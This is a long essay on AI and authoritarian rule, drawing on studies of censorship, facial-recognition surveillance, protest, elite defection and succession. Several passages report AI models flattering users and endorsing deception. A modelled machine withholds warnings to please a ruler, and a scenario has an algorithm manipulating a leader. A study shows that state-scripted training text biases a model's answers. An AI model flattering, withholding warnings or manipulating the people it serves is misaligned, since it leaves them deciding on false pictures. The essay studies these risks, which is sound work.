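Some rulers allow a little criticism because they know that silence is dangerous. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, mentions opinion polls that only officials may read and systems for receiving petitions. These can inform the government of citizens' views without revealing those views to other citizens. This difference matters in Kuran's example because the protesters had to see one another.

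Local elections can show a government which of its officials people strongly dislike. In 2011 residents of Wukan, a village in southern China, drove out local leaders they accused of selling village land. The provincial government let them hold an open election the next year, and they chose a protest leader, Lin Zuluan, as village chief. The villagers kept demanding their land back. In 2016 a court sent Lin to prison for taking bribes, a charge his supporters rejected.

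Petitions can also lose their value when the ruler judges local officials by how many there are. Beijing used to rank provinces by how many petitioners reached the capital, so local officials sent men to catch petitioners and take them home.

A critical newspaper can expose failures that a governor leaves out of his own reports. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, cites research showing that autocracies with few natural resources tend to give the media more freedom in order to get better government. Rulers with oil can more easily tolerate poor government. But Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that relying on information somebody else holds amounts to sharing power with that person. A ruler who learns from newspapers therefore shares power with whoever controls them.

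*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how China's central government has sought an internet that shows it what people complain about but doesn't help them organise. Obvious threats can draw attention to a forbidden subject, so censors also slow access to it or bury it under other posts.

### Reading behaviour instead of speech

AI seems to offer rulers a way to learn what people think without letting them speak freely. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *The Atlantic* that concentrating all information in one place, which handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, might become a great advantage for such regimes because machine learning can process all the information they collect, as central planners could not.

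The argument assumes that people's actions can reveal opinions they hide when they speak. A frightened man may praise the president, but his phone still records where he goes and his bank card records what he buys. If software can work out his opinions from these records, his praise no longer hides them. The records also reach the ruler without passing through officials who might alter them.

In 2007, Li Keqiang, who later became China's prime minister, was party secretary of Liaoning province. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, he told the US ambassador that provincial output figures were unreliable and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. Officials' promotions did not depend on the freight figures, so they had little reason to falsify them.

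Such data can show how much a province produces, but they are less useful for predicting what its people would do in a crisis. Many of the people who protested against covid restrictions in several Chinese cities in November 2022 had probably shopped and travelled like everybody else a week earlier. At the protests, people held up blank sheets of paper, which, as Anastasopoulos and Lian note, signalled dissent without using any forbidden words.

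### Officials still supply the data

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to the national disease-control centre, so that local officials could not suppress the news. The software worked, but when doctors in Wuhan began to see an unfamiliar pneumonia in December 2019, hospitals would not use it without permission, and local health officials controlled which cases they reported. According to *The New York Times*, health authorities in Beijing learned of the outbreak only when somebody leaked two internal documents online.

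Putkaradze, a mathematician, models how such concealment builds up. Suppose a ruler wants a harvest of 100 million tonnes and takes corrective action whenever reports show a shortfall. The true harvest is 80 million, but his advisers conceal 15 million of the shortfall and report 95 million, so he makes only a quarter of the correction he should. The advisers can't become more honest the next year, because a sudden drop in the figures would expose them, so the concealed amount can only grow. Once it is at least as large as the shortfall, the ruler stops taking corrective action.

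In the model, the ruler keeps good control for a few months to a year. The country then declines for many years while he believes that things are going reasonably well. Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940, but one series from one country is weak support, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that advisers never become more honest. The example suggests that AI would help the ruler if it estimated the harvest from satellite images, but not if it summarised the advisers' reports, because the summaries would repeat the 15-million-tonne error.

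Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, worry that machine learning will also reinforce its own errors, and that few people in a dictatorship are free to point them out. Suppose two provinces are equally discontented, but the southern governor hides some incidents, so the records show 60 incidents in the north and 40 in the south. The software divides 100 inspectors in the same proportion, and each finds one incident. The new records again show 60 and 40, which seems to confirm the old ones. If the software also moves ten inspectors a year to the province with the worse record, the figures become 70 and 30, then 80 and 20, although discontent has not changed in either province. In a democracy, a northern newspaper or member of parliament would probably have complained about the extra inspectors.

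### What censored text leaves out

Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausibility claims and pointed to a study by Eddie Yang, now at Purdue University, as real evidence. Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. He used a model from a Chinese social media company to approximate what censors there use.

Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased. People who expect punishment avoid sensitive subjects, so the software has fewer examples to learn from. Accuracy fell most during political crises, when people write what they had kept to themselves. More data of the same kind hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, cautions that posts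 from foreign platforms are an imperfect substitute, since the coded speech people use on Chinese platforms may be quite different.

Large language models have probably weakened this result, because they learn from text from around the world, including what exiles write, and can recognise a new kind of criticism from a few examples. But recognising a dissenting post does not show how many people agree with it, and even a better model cannot count opinions that nobody writes down.

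The text that remains after censorship also leans towards the government. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two versions linked very different adjectives to ideas such as democracy, equality and collective action.

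In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large open collection of training text for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found close matches in 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24 percent of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. They then trained a small open model on 6,400 extra documents of scripted news. When they asked it in Chinese about China's government, its answers were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. They focus on the public, but a ruler who asked such a model what people thought of him would partly be reading his own propaganda.

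### A machine instead of a frightened aide

Machines have no career or family, which makes them appealing as soldiers and might also make them franker advisers than ministers are. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has listed strategic AI advisers among the tools that could help autocracies oppress their citizens. He calls such an adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the chancellor who unified Germany, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) sees a drawback for authoritarian states. They cannot threaten or punish an AI agent, and they cannot count on its loyalty because it can only simulate it.

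So far, language models have tended to flatter. Developers train them partly on human ratings, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it praised users too readily. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone. People also trusted the flattering answers more. According to the newsletter Nonrival (2026), Stanford researchers in 2026 examined real conversations in which chatbots had reinforced users' distorted beliefs, with consequences including ruined careers and relationships.

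A ruler could guard against flattery from an AI model in ways that don't work with ministers. He could hide which plan was his, attribute it to a rival, or tell ten copies of the model to find the strongest objection to it. But the people who train the model may be afraid to let it criticise him, because engineers could damage their careers if their model called the leader's favourite project a failure. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

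Harari has also become more doubtful about what AI offers dictators. In *Nexus* (2024), he imagines a security algorithm waking a leader at four in the morning to warn him that the defence minister is about to kill him. If the leader ignores the warning and it is true, he dies, but if he always believes such warnings, the algorithm in effect chooses his ministers. Harari argues that dictatorships are especially exposed to this kind of manipulation because influencing one suspicious man is enough. The warning might also be an ordinary false alarm, or the work of an engineer who controls what the leader sees.

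### The emperor's papers

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) finds older examples in imperial China, where power repeatedly shifted to the people who handled the emperor's information while he kept the formal right to decide.

In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chief minister of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him which animal it was. Some said nothing, some agreed with Zhao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted, and after that the officials were too frightened to contradict him. Niu compares this to training that rewards a model for agreeing with its user.

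After An Lushan's rebellion, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers because they wanted military orders to move faster than the civil service could send them. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others, so they no longer needed to forge anything. If news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision. Niu compares the eunuchs' power to that of the software that chooses which documents a language model reads. If 1,000 reports arrive in a day and a ruler sees a summary of the 20 that the software ranks highest, he does not know what was in the other 980.

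The Ming dynasty's founder abolished the post of chief minister in 1380, after executing a minister he accused of plotting. That removed a possible rival but left more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries eventually began attaching a suggested reply to each document, which the emperor could approve or rewrite. Rewriting meant working through the case himself, so he usually approved. A ruler who signs replies drafted by AI would face the same choice many more times a day.

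A ruler can lose much of his control over decisions without becoming easier to overthrow, partly because the people who decide in his name still need his approval. Ming emperors approved drafts for two centuries and mostly died on the throne. But Zhao Gao forced the Qin emperor to kill himself soon after the episode with the deer, and Tang eunuchs murdered at least one emperor and installed several others, although the dynasty lasted until 907.

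### When mistakes threaten the ruler

Ignorance doesn't always bring down a dictator either. In 1958 Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly twice the later official figure. The state took its share based on the reported harvest, and tens of millions of people starved in the following years. Mao Zedong lost some authority but stayed in power.

Egorov and Sonin offer a theory of why such errors become more likely as a dictatorship grows harsher. They call the result a degenerate autocracy, and it develops in four steps:

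1. A ruler kills or imprisons his opponents, which makes a challenge less likely for a while.
2. Anyone who overthrows him now has more reason to kill him, because he has shown what he would do if he returned to power.
3. Since losing power would be so much worse for him, he puts loyalty ahead of ability when he chooses aides.
4. Less able aides give him worse advice, and he makes more mistakes.

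A ruler can't undo this reputation, so he has little to lose by repressing again. Not every autocracy follows this path. In Venezuela between 1830 and 1910, ten leaders returned to power after losing it, which suggests that leaders often survived losing power. Francisco Franco appointed able economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, after repression had fallen sharply.

An aide in this model doesn't have to join a plot. He betrays the ruler by telling him that he is safe when he is in danger, so that the ruler skips a costly precaution, such as making concessions. Let w be the value of staying loyal, π the punishment for a traitor if the ruler survives, q the chance that the ruler is in danger and θ the chance that the aide judges the danger correctly. An aide who sees danger lies if the opposition's reward is worth more than

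w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

As in the earlier examples, w is 4 and π is 10. Suppose the ruler is in danger in 40 percent of crises. An aide who is right 90 percent of the time lies for any reward above about 6.3. One who is right 75 percent of the time lies only for more than 11, because he is less sure that the ruler will fall. Suppose the opposition offers more than 6.3 in 40 percent of crises and more than 11 in only 5 percent. The table shows how often the ruler then loses power in a crisis, and includes two machines that are right 90 percent of the time.

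| Adviser | Adviser hid the danger | Adviser missed the danger | Ruler loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able aide | 14.4% | 4% | 18.4% |
| Weaker aide | 1.5% | 10% | 11.5% |
| Frank machine | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Machine that withholds 40% of its warnings to please him | 14.4% | 4% | 18.4% |

The weaker aide is safer for the ruler but raises more false alarms. With him, the ruler takes needless precautions in about 14 percent of crises, compared with 4 percent with the able aide. A ruler who expects a quiet retirement may prefer the able aide, while one who expects execution will accept the extra false alarms. An AI system that reported frankly would spare him the choice, but one that flattered him this much would be as dangerous as the able aide.

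Egorov and Sonin's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. During his long rule, Vladimir Putin came to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and gave high posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion he ignored experts who did not fully support it. Three days before it began, in a televised meeting, he told his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, to speak plainly. Naryshkin was so flustered that he endorsed annexing two Ukrainian regions, when the question was whether to recognise their independence. Egorov and Sonin attribute the decision to invade to the inner circle's failure to warn Putin of the likely disaster, not to treason.

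The invasion is imperfect evidence for the theory. Many American officials, who had no reason to fear Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so part of Putin's error came from how hard it was to foresee Ukraine's resistance. Egorov and Sonin concede that people can find reasons why any disastrous decision made sense at the time.

Putin was also still in power four years after the invasion. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina, by contrast, lost power within days of his army's surrender in the Falkland Islands in 1982, because his fellow officers could still remove him. Saddam Hussein had no colleagues who could remove him, and he ruled for another 12 years after his defeat in Kuwait in 1991 before misjudging the United States again.

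## Control of the population and its effect on the elite

Dictatorships use most of their AI to watch ordinary people, who rarely bring down a ruler without help from insiders. Researchers have tested whether this surveillance makes protest less likely, but hardly any have tested how a quieter population affects the generals, ministers and party chiefs around the ruler. Any answer therefore has to rely on older theories and a handful of cases.

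### Facial recognition and protest in China

Police buy surveillance where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison of Chinese cities could wrongly suggest that facial recognition causes unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses the weather to avoid this problem.

They combined news reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records for China's prefectures, the level of government between the province and the county. The records included 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. When unrest rose in a prefecture, its security agencies bought more facial-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the following quarter.

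To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the researchers needed a cause of unrest unrelated to the police. They used weather, because people are readier to gather in some conditions than in others. From 18 weather measurements, a statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted unrest, particularly on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers could then check whether equally favourable weather produced less unrest where the police already owned more facial recognition technology.

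An increase of one standard deviation in police purchases of facial recognition (roughly the gap between an average prefecture and a typical high buyer) cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and public banks also made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result does not just reflect modern, well-run local government.

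The estimated one-quarter reduction is uncertain. In the simplest version of the calculation, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The contracts show what the police bought but not how they used it. Because the unrest figures come from news reports, a police force that kept protests out of the news would look like one that prevented them. The researchers reply that Chinese censors mostly left local unrest alone in those years, and that the study's counts resemble those from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster.

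Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats. Few of them endangered the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression funds better software, which in turn makes repression more effective. The companies also gain a reason to want the regime to last.

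### More arrests and slower welfare spending

A government that can identify its opponents may treat everyone else worse. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, distinguishes radicals, who will organise a protest, from moderates, who will join if somebody else does. A government that can't tell them apart has to give everyone benefits to keep the moderates content. One that can find the radicals may prefer to arrest them and give everyone else less.

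Suppose, as an invented example, that a county has 10,000 discontented people, 100 of them radicals. Better clinics would cost 100 yuan per discontented person, or 1 million yuan in total, and would keep the moderates from protesting. Each arrest costs 5,000 yuan. If one arrest in 20 catches a radical, catching all 100 takes 2,000 arrests and costs 10 million yuan, so the county builds clinics. If one arrest in two catches a radical, catching all 100 takes 200 arrests and costs 1 million yuan, the same as the clinics.

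Xu tested the idea on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security began planning in 1998. Its first phase linked databases of residents to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a petitioner on the police blacklist buys a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

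About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, while about 280 took longer. Xu compared how budgets changed in the two groups, which removes any lasting difference between them. After 2005, counties in the early group spent about 12 percent more than expected on police, prosecutors and courts. A more cautious estimate is about 4 percent. Welfare and agricultural spending still rose in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere, and education spending hardly differed. The total shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra money for security, so the counties were not just moving money between budgets.

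To study the second phase, Xu used a US congressional commission's list of Chinese political prisoners, which covers 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. The average county had about 0.13 detentions a year. Detentions rose by about 0.1 a year in the 660 counties that piloted the cameras, almost doubling. The gap between these counties and the others had closed by 2017. Xu could not tell whether this was because the police had already arrested most of the activists or because people had learned to hide.

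The main weakness of Xu's study is how it identified early prefectures. Xu used a ministry award for excellent work, so these prefectures may have had abler police chiefs who would have won larger budgets anyway. Spending in early and other prefectures had moved in parallel before 2005, which makes this less likely. The prisoner list includes only people human rights groups heard about. The study also doesn't measure protest, so it can't show that the arrests prevented any. Much of the system was closer to a set of linked databases than to AI. Better software might shift budgets even further, but this is a guess.

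### Comparing dictatorships

Protest has become more dangerous to dictatorships as a whole. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020) reports that coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16 percent. Of the regimes that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9 percent and protests 23 percent. These figures count regimes, whereas Svolik counted leaders, and a coup that replaces one general with another often leaves the regime in place.

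The three political scientists used experts' yearly ratings of how far each government monitored, censored or shut down social media and the internet. They combined the ratings into one score and followed each dictatorship over time. When a regime's score rose by one unit, a large change, its chance of facing at least one protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. The number of protests fell by 6 to 10 percent.

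Cambodia shows how hard it is to interpret such a result. After a fraudulent election in 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. The government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafés in one province, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and took new powers over telephone companies. The protest data show 36 events in 2014 and one in 2017. But the police also opened fire on striking garment workers in January 2014, and the courts dissolved the main opposition party in November 2017, so the score can't separate the effect of the digital controls from that of other repression.

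*The Digital Dictators* (2020), an essay the same three scholars had published in Foreign Affairs a month earlier, suggested that citizens who assume they are being watched change their behaviour, so the regime need not resort to physical repression. In their data, however, regimes also tortured and killed more when they stepped up digital repression. Surveillance helped the police identify people to arrest. Egypt's government, for example, planted software on dissidents' phones to read their messages and track their movements, and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

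The evidence that digital repression helps regimes last longer is weak. Regimes that scored one unit higher on digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. This difference is not statistically significant under other standard methods. When a regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed.

Regimes collapse too rarely for this to show that digital repression has no effect on survival. The data cover roughly 60 dictatorships at a time over 17 years and contain 41 collapses. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need well over a century of such data to reliably detect a fall in the yearly risk of collapse from 3.8 to 2.8 percent.

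Some of the 15 highest-scoring regimes in the study have still fallen. An uprising toppled Tunisia's in 2011, the army ended Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan in 2019 after months of protest, and Sheikh Hasina's in Bangladesh fell in 2024. Feldstein and Joshi add Nepal, where young protesters drove out an elected government in 2025.

### Health codes and the protests of 2022

During the covid pandemic, China put almost its whole population under automatic control. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and the colour decided whether they could board a train, enter a shop or leave home. Most people had little idea how the app chose a colour, and the codes were hard to appeal.

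In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of 1,317 bank customers red to stop them protesting over frozen deposits. The misuse became a national scandal, and the city punished five officials. About a thousand customers returned in July to protest outside the central bank's local branch, where men in plain clothes beat them. The next day, regulators announced that they would begin repaying smaller depositors. The red codes had delayed the protest by a few weeks and given people another grievance.

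That October, a man hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked the lockdowns and called Xi Jinping a dictator. In November, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for slowing the rescue. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions.

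Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for a pattern in which a government tightens its controls until it has punished too many innocent people, then loosens them abruptly to contain the anger. They may blame the software too much, because two months of confinement would probably have enraged the people of Shanghai even if officials had used paper passes instead.

The surveillance system was more useful after the protests, because identifying people who have attended a protest is much easier than predicting who will. Police traced people whose phones had been near the gatherings, called them in for questioning and detained some of them.

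No senior figure broke with Xi over the protests. He had filled the party's top committee with his allies at a congress in October, so few people in the leadership had the standing to use the unrest against him.

### Counting protests that censors delete

The American organisation Freedom House runs the China Dissent Monitor, which collects reports of protest from news outlets, civil society groups and Chinese social media. It recorded 5,343 events in 2025, up 44 percent from 3,704 in 2024 (*China Dissent Monitor 2025*). In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an essay for a Norwegian peace research institute, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) take the rise as a sign that surveillance has limits. They argue that unpaid wages and seized land still make people angry, and that constant monitoring may erode the public trust that keeps people off the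 streets.

The Monitor's count then fell to 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) attributes much of the drop to a censorship campaign that began on 12 February and targeted posts that "incite negative feelings". It estimates that the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, halved. In the third quarter the count was 948, a third lower than a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) in *中國「異見」遍地開花*.

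If censorship can explain the fall, looser censorship could explain part of the rise. The Monitor thinks that China has about 100,000 collective protests a year and that censors hide most of them, according to *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. If there were 100,000 protests in both years, the Monitor saw 3.7 percent of them in 2024 and 5.3 percent in 2025. A difference that small could come from better search methods or less thorough censorship.

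A real rise in protests would still be compatible with the findings of *AI-tocracy*, because surveillance could have prevented many protests while China's property slump caused even more. *AI-tocracy* compared places with more and less facial recognition at the same time, while the Monitor follows the whole country from year to year. The property market slumped after 2021, leaving builders unpaid and flats unfinished. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 percent of the recorded protests and homeowners led 27 percent.

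### Iran in January 2026

After the protests of 2022 and 2023, Iran installed cameras with AI software to identify women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking the rules. In January 2026, protests that had begun over the collapse of the currency spread to all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe them as the largest since the 1979 revolution, with millions of people taking part.

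The cameras did not stop the protests. The government cut off the internet, and its forces, helped by foreign Shia militias, fired live ammunition into the crowds. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The government acknowledged a little over 3,100 deaths, and HRANA, a US-based monitoring group, had confirmed about 7,000 by February. The shutdown and the pressure on victims' families make every figure uncertain, but even the lowest would make this one of the worst killings of protesters in decades.

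The killings emptied the streets, but nobody can say how long the effect would have lasted, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March.

Iran and Bangladesh both had heavy digital controls, but crowds still filled the streets. The outcome depended on the armed forces. In August 2024 Bangladesh's army chief told Hasina that his soldiers would not enforce her curfew. She fled the country, and the army kept its position under the interim government. The commanders of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a force created to defend the regime, could expect trial or death if the protesters won. There was no public sign in January that any of them had broken with Khamenei.

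### Does a quiet population help the ruler against his elite?

Surveillance that prevents protests would spare a ruler such a test. It could also change how much he depends on his elite the rest of the time. One argument holds that he can afford to share less:

1. Surveillance makes an uprising less likely.
2. The ruler shares power and money partly because he needs insiders to keep the population under control.
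3. With less to fear from the population, he needs those insiders less.
4. He takes back some of what he gave them, and they can't stop him.

Svolik's book supports the second premise. A ruler who faces a serious threat from below has to strengthen his army, which can then demand policies and money in return. Xu suggests that surveillance reduces a dictator's reliance on soldiers, and therefore the risk of a coup, but leaves this as a question for future research. *AI-tocracy* provides the closest evidence. It finds that a year after buying facial recognition, Chinese police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new staff worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is weak evidence about generals, though, because patrol officers don't stage coups.

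The third premise also leaves out the people who run the surveillance. By 2011 China was spending more on internal security than on its army. Zhou Yongkang, who sat on the party's top committee, was in charge of internal security, including the police and the courts. Surveillance may have made the army less necessary for controlling citizens, but it also made Zhou more powerful. When he retired in 2012, his post lost its seat on the committee. Xi then had him investigated, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison on charges of bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. Many observers also saw the case as a way to remove a rival who had his own network.

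The opposing argument is that fear of the population holds an elite together:

1. Members of the elite quarrel over money and posts, but accept one leader because they fear an uprising more than they fear him.
2. Surveillance makes the population quiet.
3. The elite comes to feel safe.
4. Its members return to their quarrels, and some of them move against the ruler.

The political scientist Dan Slater developed the first premise in *Ordering Power* (2010), a study of seven Southeast Asian countries. He argues that after deadly riots between Malays and Chinese in Kuala Lumpur in May 1969, frightened businessmen, officials and middle-class families in Malaysia accepted higher taxes and a stronger ruling party in return for order. He calls such an arrangement a protection pact. In the Philippines, the rich felt less threatened by unrest in the cities. Ferdinand Marcos had to win their support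 with favours, and many of them abandoned him in the 1980s when he had fewer to give.

Levitsky and Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) makes a similar argument about regimes founded in social revolutions, including those of China and Iran. These regimes' radical policies provoked wars or armed resistance. Those that survived emerged with a united leadership, a loyal army and few organised rivals, and they lasted much longer on average than other dictatorships.

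These books show how a threat can unite an elite, but they provide less evidence for the last two premises, about what happens when the threat goes away. A party that controls the army doesn't lose that control as soon as protests stop. Levitsky and Way expect unity to weaken as the generation that fought the war dies, but that takes decades. Malaysia's ruling coalition held power for almost half a century after the riots, then lost in 2018 to an opposition led by its own former prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad. Fading fear may have made it easier for him to change sides, but a huge corruption scandal probably mattered more.

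The absence of protests also does not necessarily make the elite feel safe. Officials who read surveillance reports may know better than anyone how unpopular the regime is. A ruler can keep the elite afraid too. In 2013, Chinese officials had to watch a documentary about the fall of the Soviet Communist Party, which party leaders presented as a warning of what would happen to them if discipline failed.

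### What the elite expects from the crowd

Jack Paine's 2021 article *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* helps to show when each argument applies. He considers a dictator who faces an elite that could overthrow him and a population that could overthrow both him and the elite. In his model, the danger from the population can make the elite either more or less of a threat to the dictator, depending on how its members expect to fare after a popular takeover.

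The general from the earlier examples gets 10 from a successful coup, −10 from a failed one and 4 from staying loyal, and his coup would have an 80 percent chance of success. Suppose an uprising would have a 10 percent chance of toppling a united regime and a 30 percent chance of toppling one that has just been through a coup. If the uprising succeeds, the general either loses everything (−10) or keeps his pension and some influence (3).

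| Situation | Value of loyalty | Value of joining a coup | Does he join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising possible, he would lose everything | 2.6 | 1.2 | No |
| Uprising possible, he would keep his pension | 3.9 | 4.3 | Yes |
| No chance of an uprising | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| No chance of an uprising, and the ruler has cut a coup's chance to 60 percent | 4 | 2 | No |

If a general is loyal only because he fears the crowd, surveillance that removes this fear would lead him to join a plot against the ruler, as Slater's argument would suggest. A general who was already a danger to the ruler could also have stood aside while protesters won, as Egypt's generals did in 2011. Surveillance protects the ruler from that danger by taking away the option.

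The last row shows the outcome expected under the first argument. The ruler uses the quiet years to move troops out of the general's command, so the general can no longer overthrow him. This is another route to personalisation. The order of events matters because the general has a reason to act as soon as the population is quiet, while the ruler needs time to weaken him.

Foreign events, like surveillance, can change what an elite expects. F. W. de Klerk, South Africa's last white president, lifted the ban on the African National Congress in February 1990. He later said that the fall of the Berlin Wall had made this easier, because he no longer feared that the movement would bring Soviet communism. Protest continued, but part of the elite had become less afraid of what would follow if the protesters won.

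On this reasoning, using AI to keep the population quiet both helps and hurts rulers like Iran's, whose commanders have good reason to fear the public. It should be more useful to rulers whose officers could live comfortably under the opposition. These predictions follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has tested them on regimes that use AI.

### Evidence that could settle the question

To test these two arguments, researchers would need to follow the elite in each dictatorship before and after a large purchase of surveillance technology. If the technology strengthens the ruler against the elite, cabinets should shrink and purges and the personalism score should rise, without more coup attempts. If it weakens the elite's ties to the ruler, defections and coup attempts should increase, especially where the elite had most to fear from the public. An increase in purges alone would fit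 both arguments, because a ruler may purge people who have become dangerous as well as people he no longer needs.

The best methods so far compare prefectures within China, which has hundreds of them. Researchers could copy Xu's design to see whether county leaders lost money or posts after the system arrived, but county leaders cannot overthrow Xi. Comparisons between countries include leaders who can be overthrown, but there are few such countries, and they differ in many other ways. The rise of protest and the decline of coups after 2000 would fit the idea that frightened elites stay united. But the end of the Cold War could also explain the decline of coups, because Western governments then became more willing to cut off aid to officers who seized power.

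Archives could help more than statistics. After East Germany collapsed, historians could read what its leaders had known about the public and what they had said to each other about Honecker. Historians do not yet have such access to the files of any regime that relied heavily on AI.

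## Succession and the collapse of personal rule

A ruler who keeps both his generals and the crowd in check will eventually die or become too ill to govern. The steps he took to stay safe then create a problem for the people he leaves behind, because he has made sure that no deputy has a following and no committee can decide much without him. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) call the absence of any alternative to Vladimir Putin perhaps the most important factor sustaining his rule, but they expect it to make an eventual handover precarious.

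### When a dictator dies in office

Many observers expect a dictator's death to bring chaos or reform, and it usually brings neither. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) covers all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The two scholars summarise the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

| | After a death in office | After other kinds of exit |
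|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the change | 6% | 32% |

When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave his powers to the chairman of the Senate. The elite instead passed them to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the regime otherwise stayed intact. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that the people around a dying ruler have already chosen to support him, and that fighting each other would endanger their privileges.

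The table understates the danger of a ruler's death because the other exits include coups and revolts, which are often attempts to bring down the regime. An ordinary year is a fairer comparison. About 4.6 percent of dictatorships fell in an average year in the data that Wright, Frantz and Geddes used to study oil, while 13 percent fell within a year of a ruler's death. At the ordinary rate, however, about 21 percent would fall within five years, close to the 24 percent that fell within five years of a death. A death may therefore mostly hasten collapses that would have happened anyway. The ordinary rate and the rates after a death come from data sets that cover different countries and years, and the rulers who died in office had lasted 16 years on average, so their regimes may have been unusually strong.

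Personal rule makes a leader's death more dangerous for the regime. When the leader died, 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6 percent of those with a strong party or another institution that could manage the succession. The gap is based on roughly ten collapses, so its size is uncertain.

Since the Cold War, personalist rulers who lasted at least 20 years have most often left power by dying. According to *After Putin*, 40 percent of them died in office, protests removed 20 percent and civil wars removed 13 percent. Democracy followed within a year in only 20 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for rulers of any kind who had held power for less than 20 years. If the long-serving ruler was 65 or older when he left, the share fell to 8 percent. Repression did tend to ease in the five years after these long-serving rulers left.

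Personalist regimes usually fall to force, and democracy is less likely to follow than after party rule. Geddes and colleagues found that after 1990 about half of personalist collapses led to democracy, against two-thirds of party collapses. Both shares are higher than the 20 percent above because many regimes outlast their longtime rulers.

Even when democracy followed, only 36 percent of fallen personalist rulers escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 80 percent of party leaders. Geddes and colleagues suggest that personalist regimes lack a professional army or well-developed party that could enforce a promise of immunity. *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (2011), a study of 108 countries, argues that parties make democracy more likely because they protect the old elite's interests after the transition. A ruler who weakens his party therefore gives his inner circle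 more reason to fight on.

### The crown-prince problem

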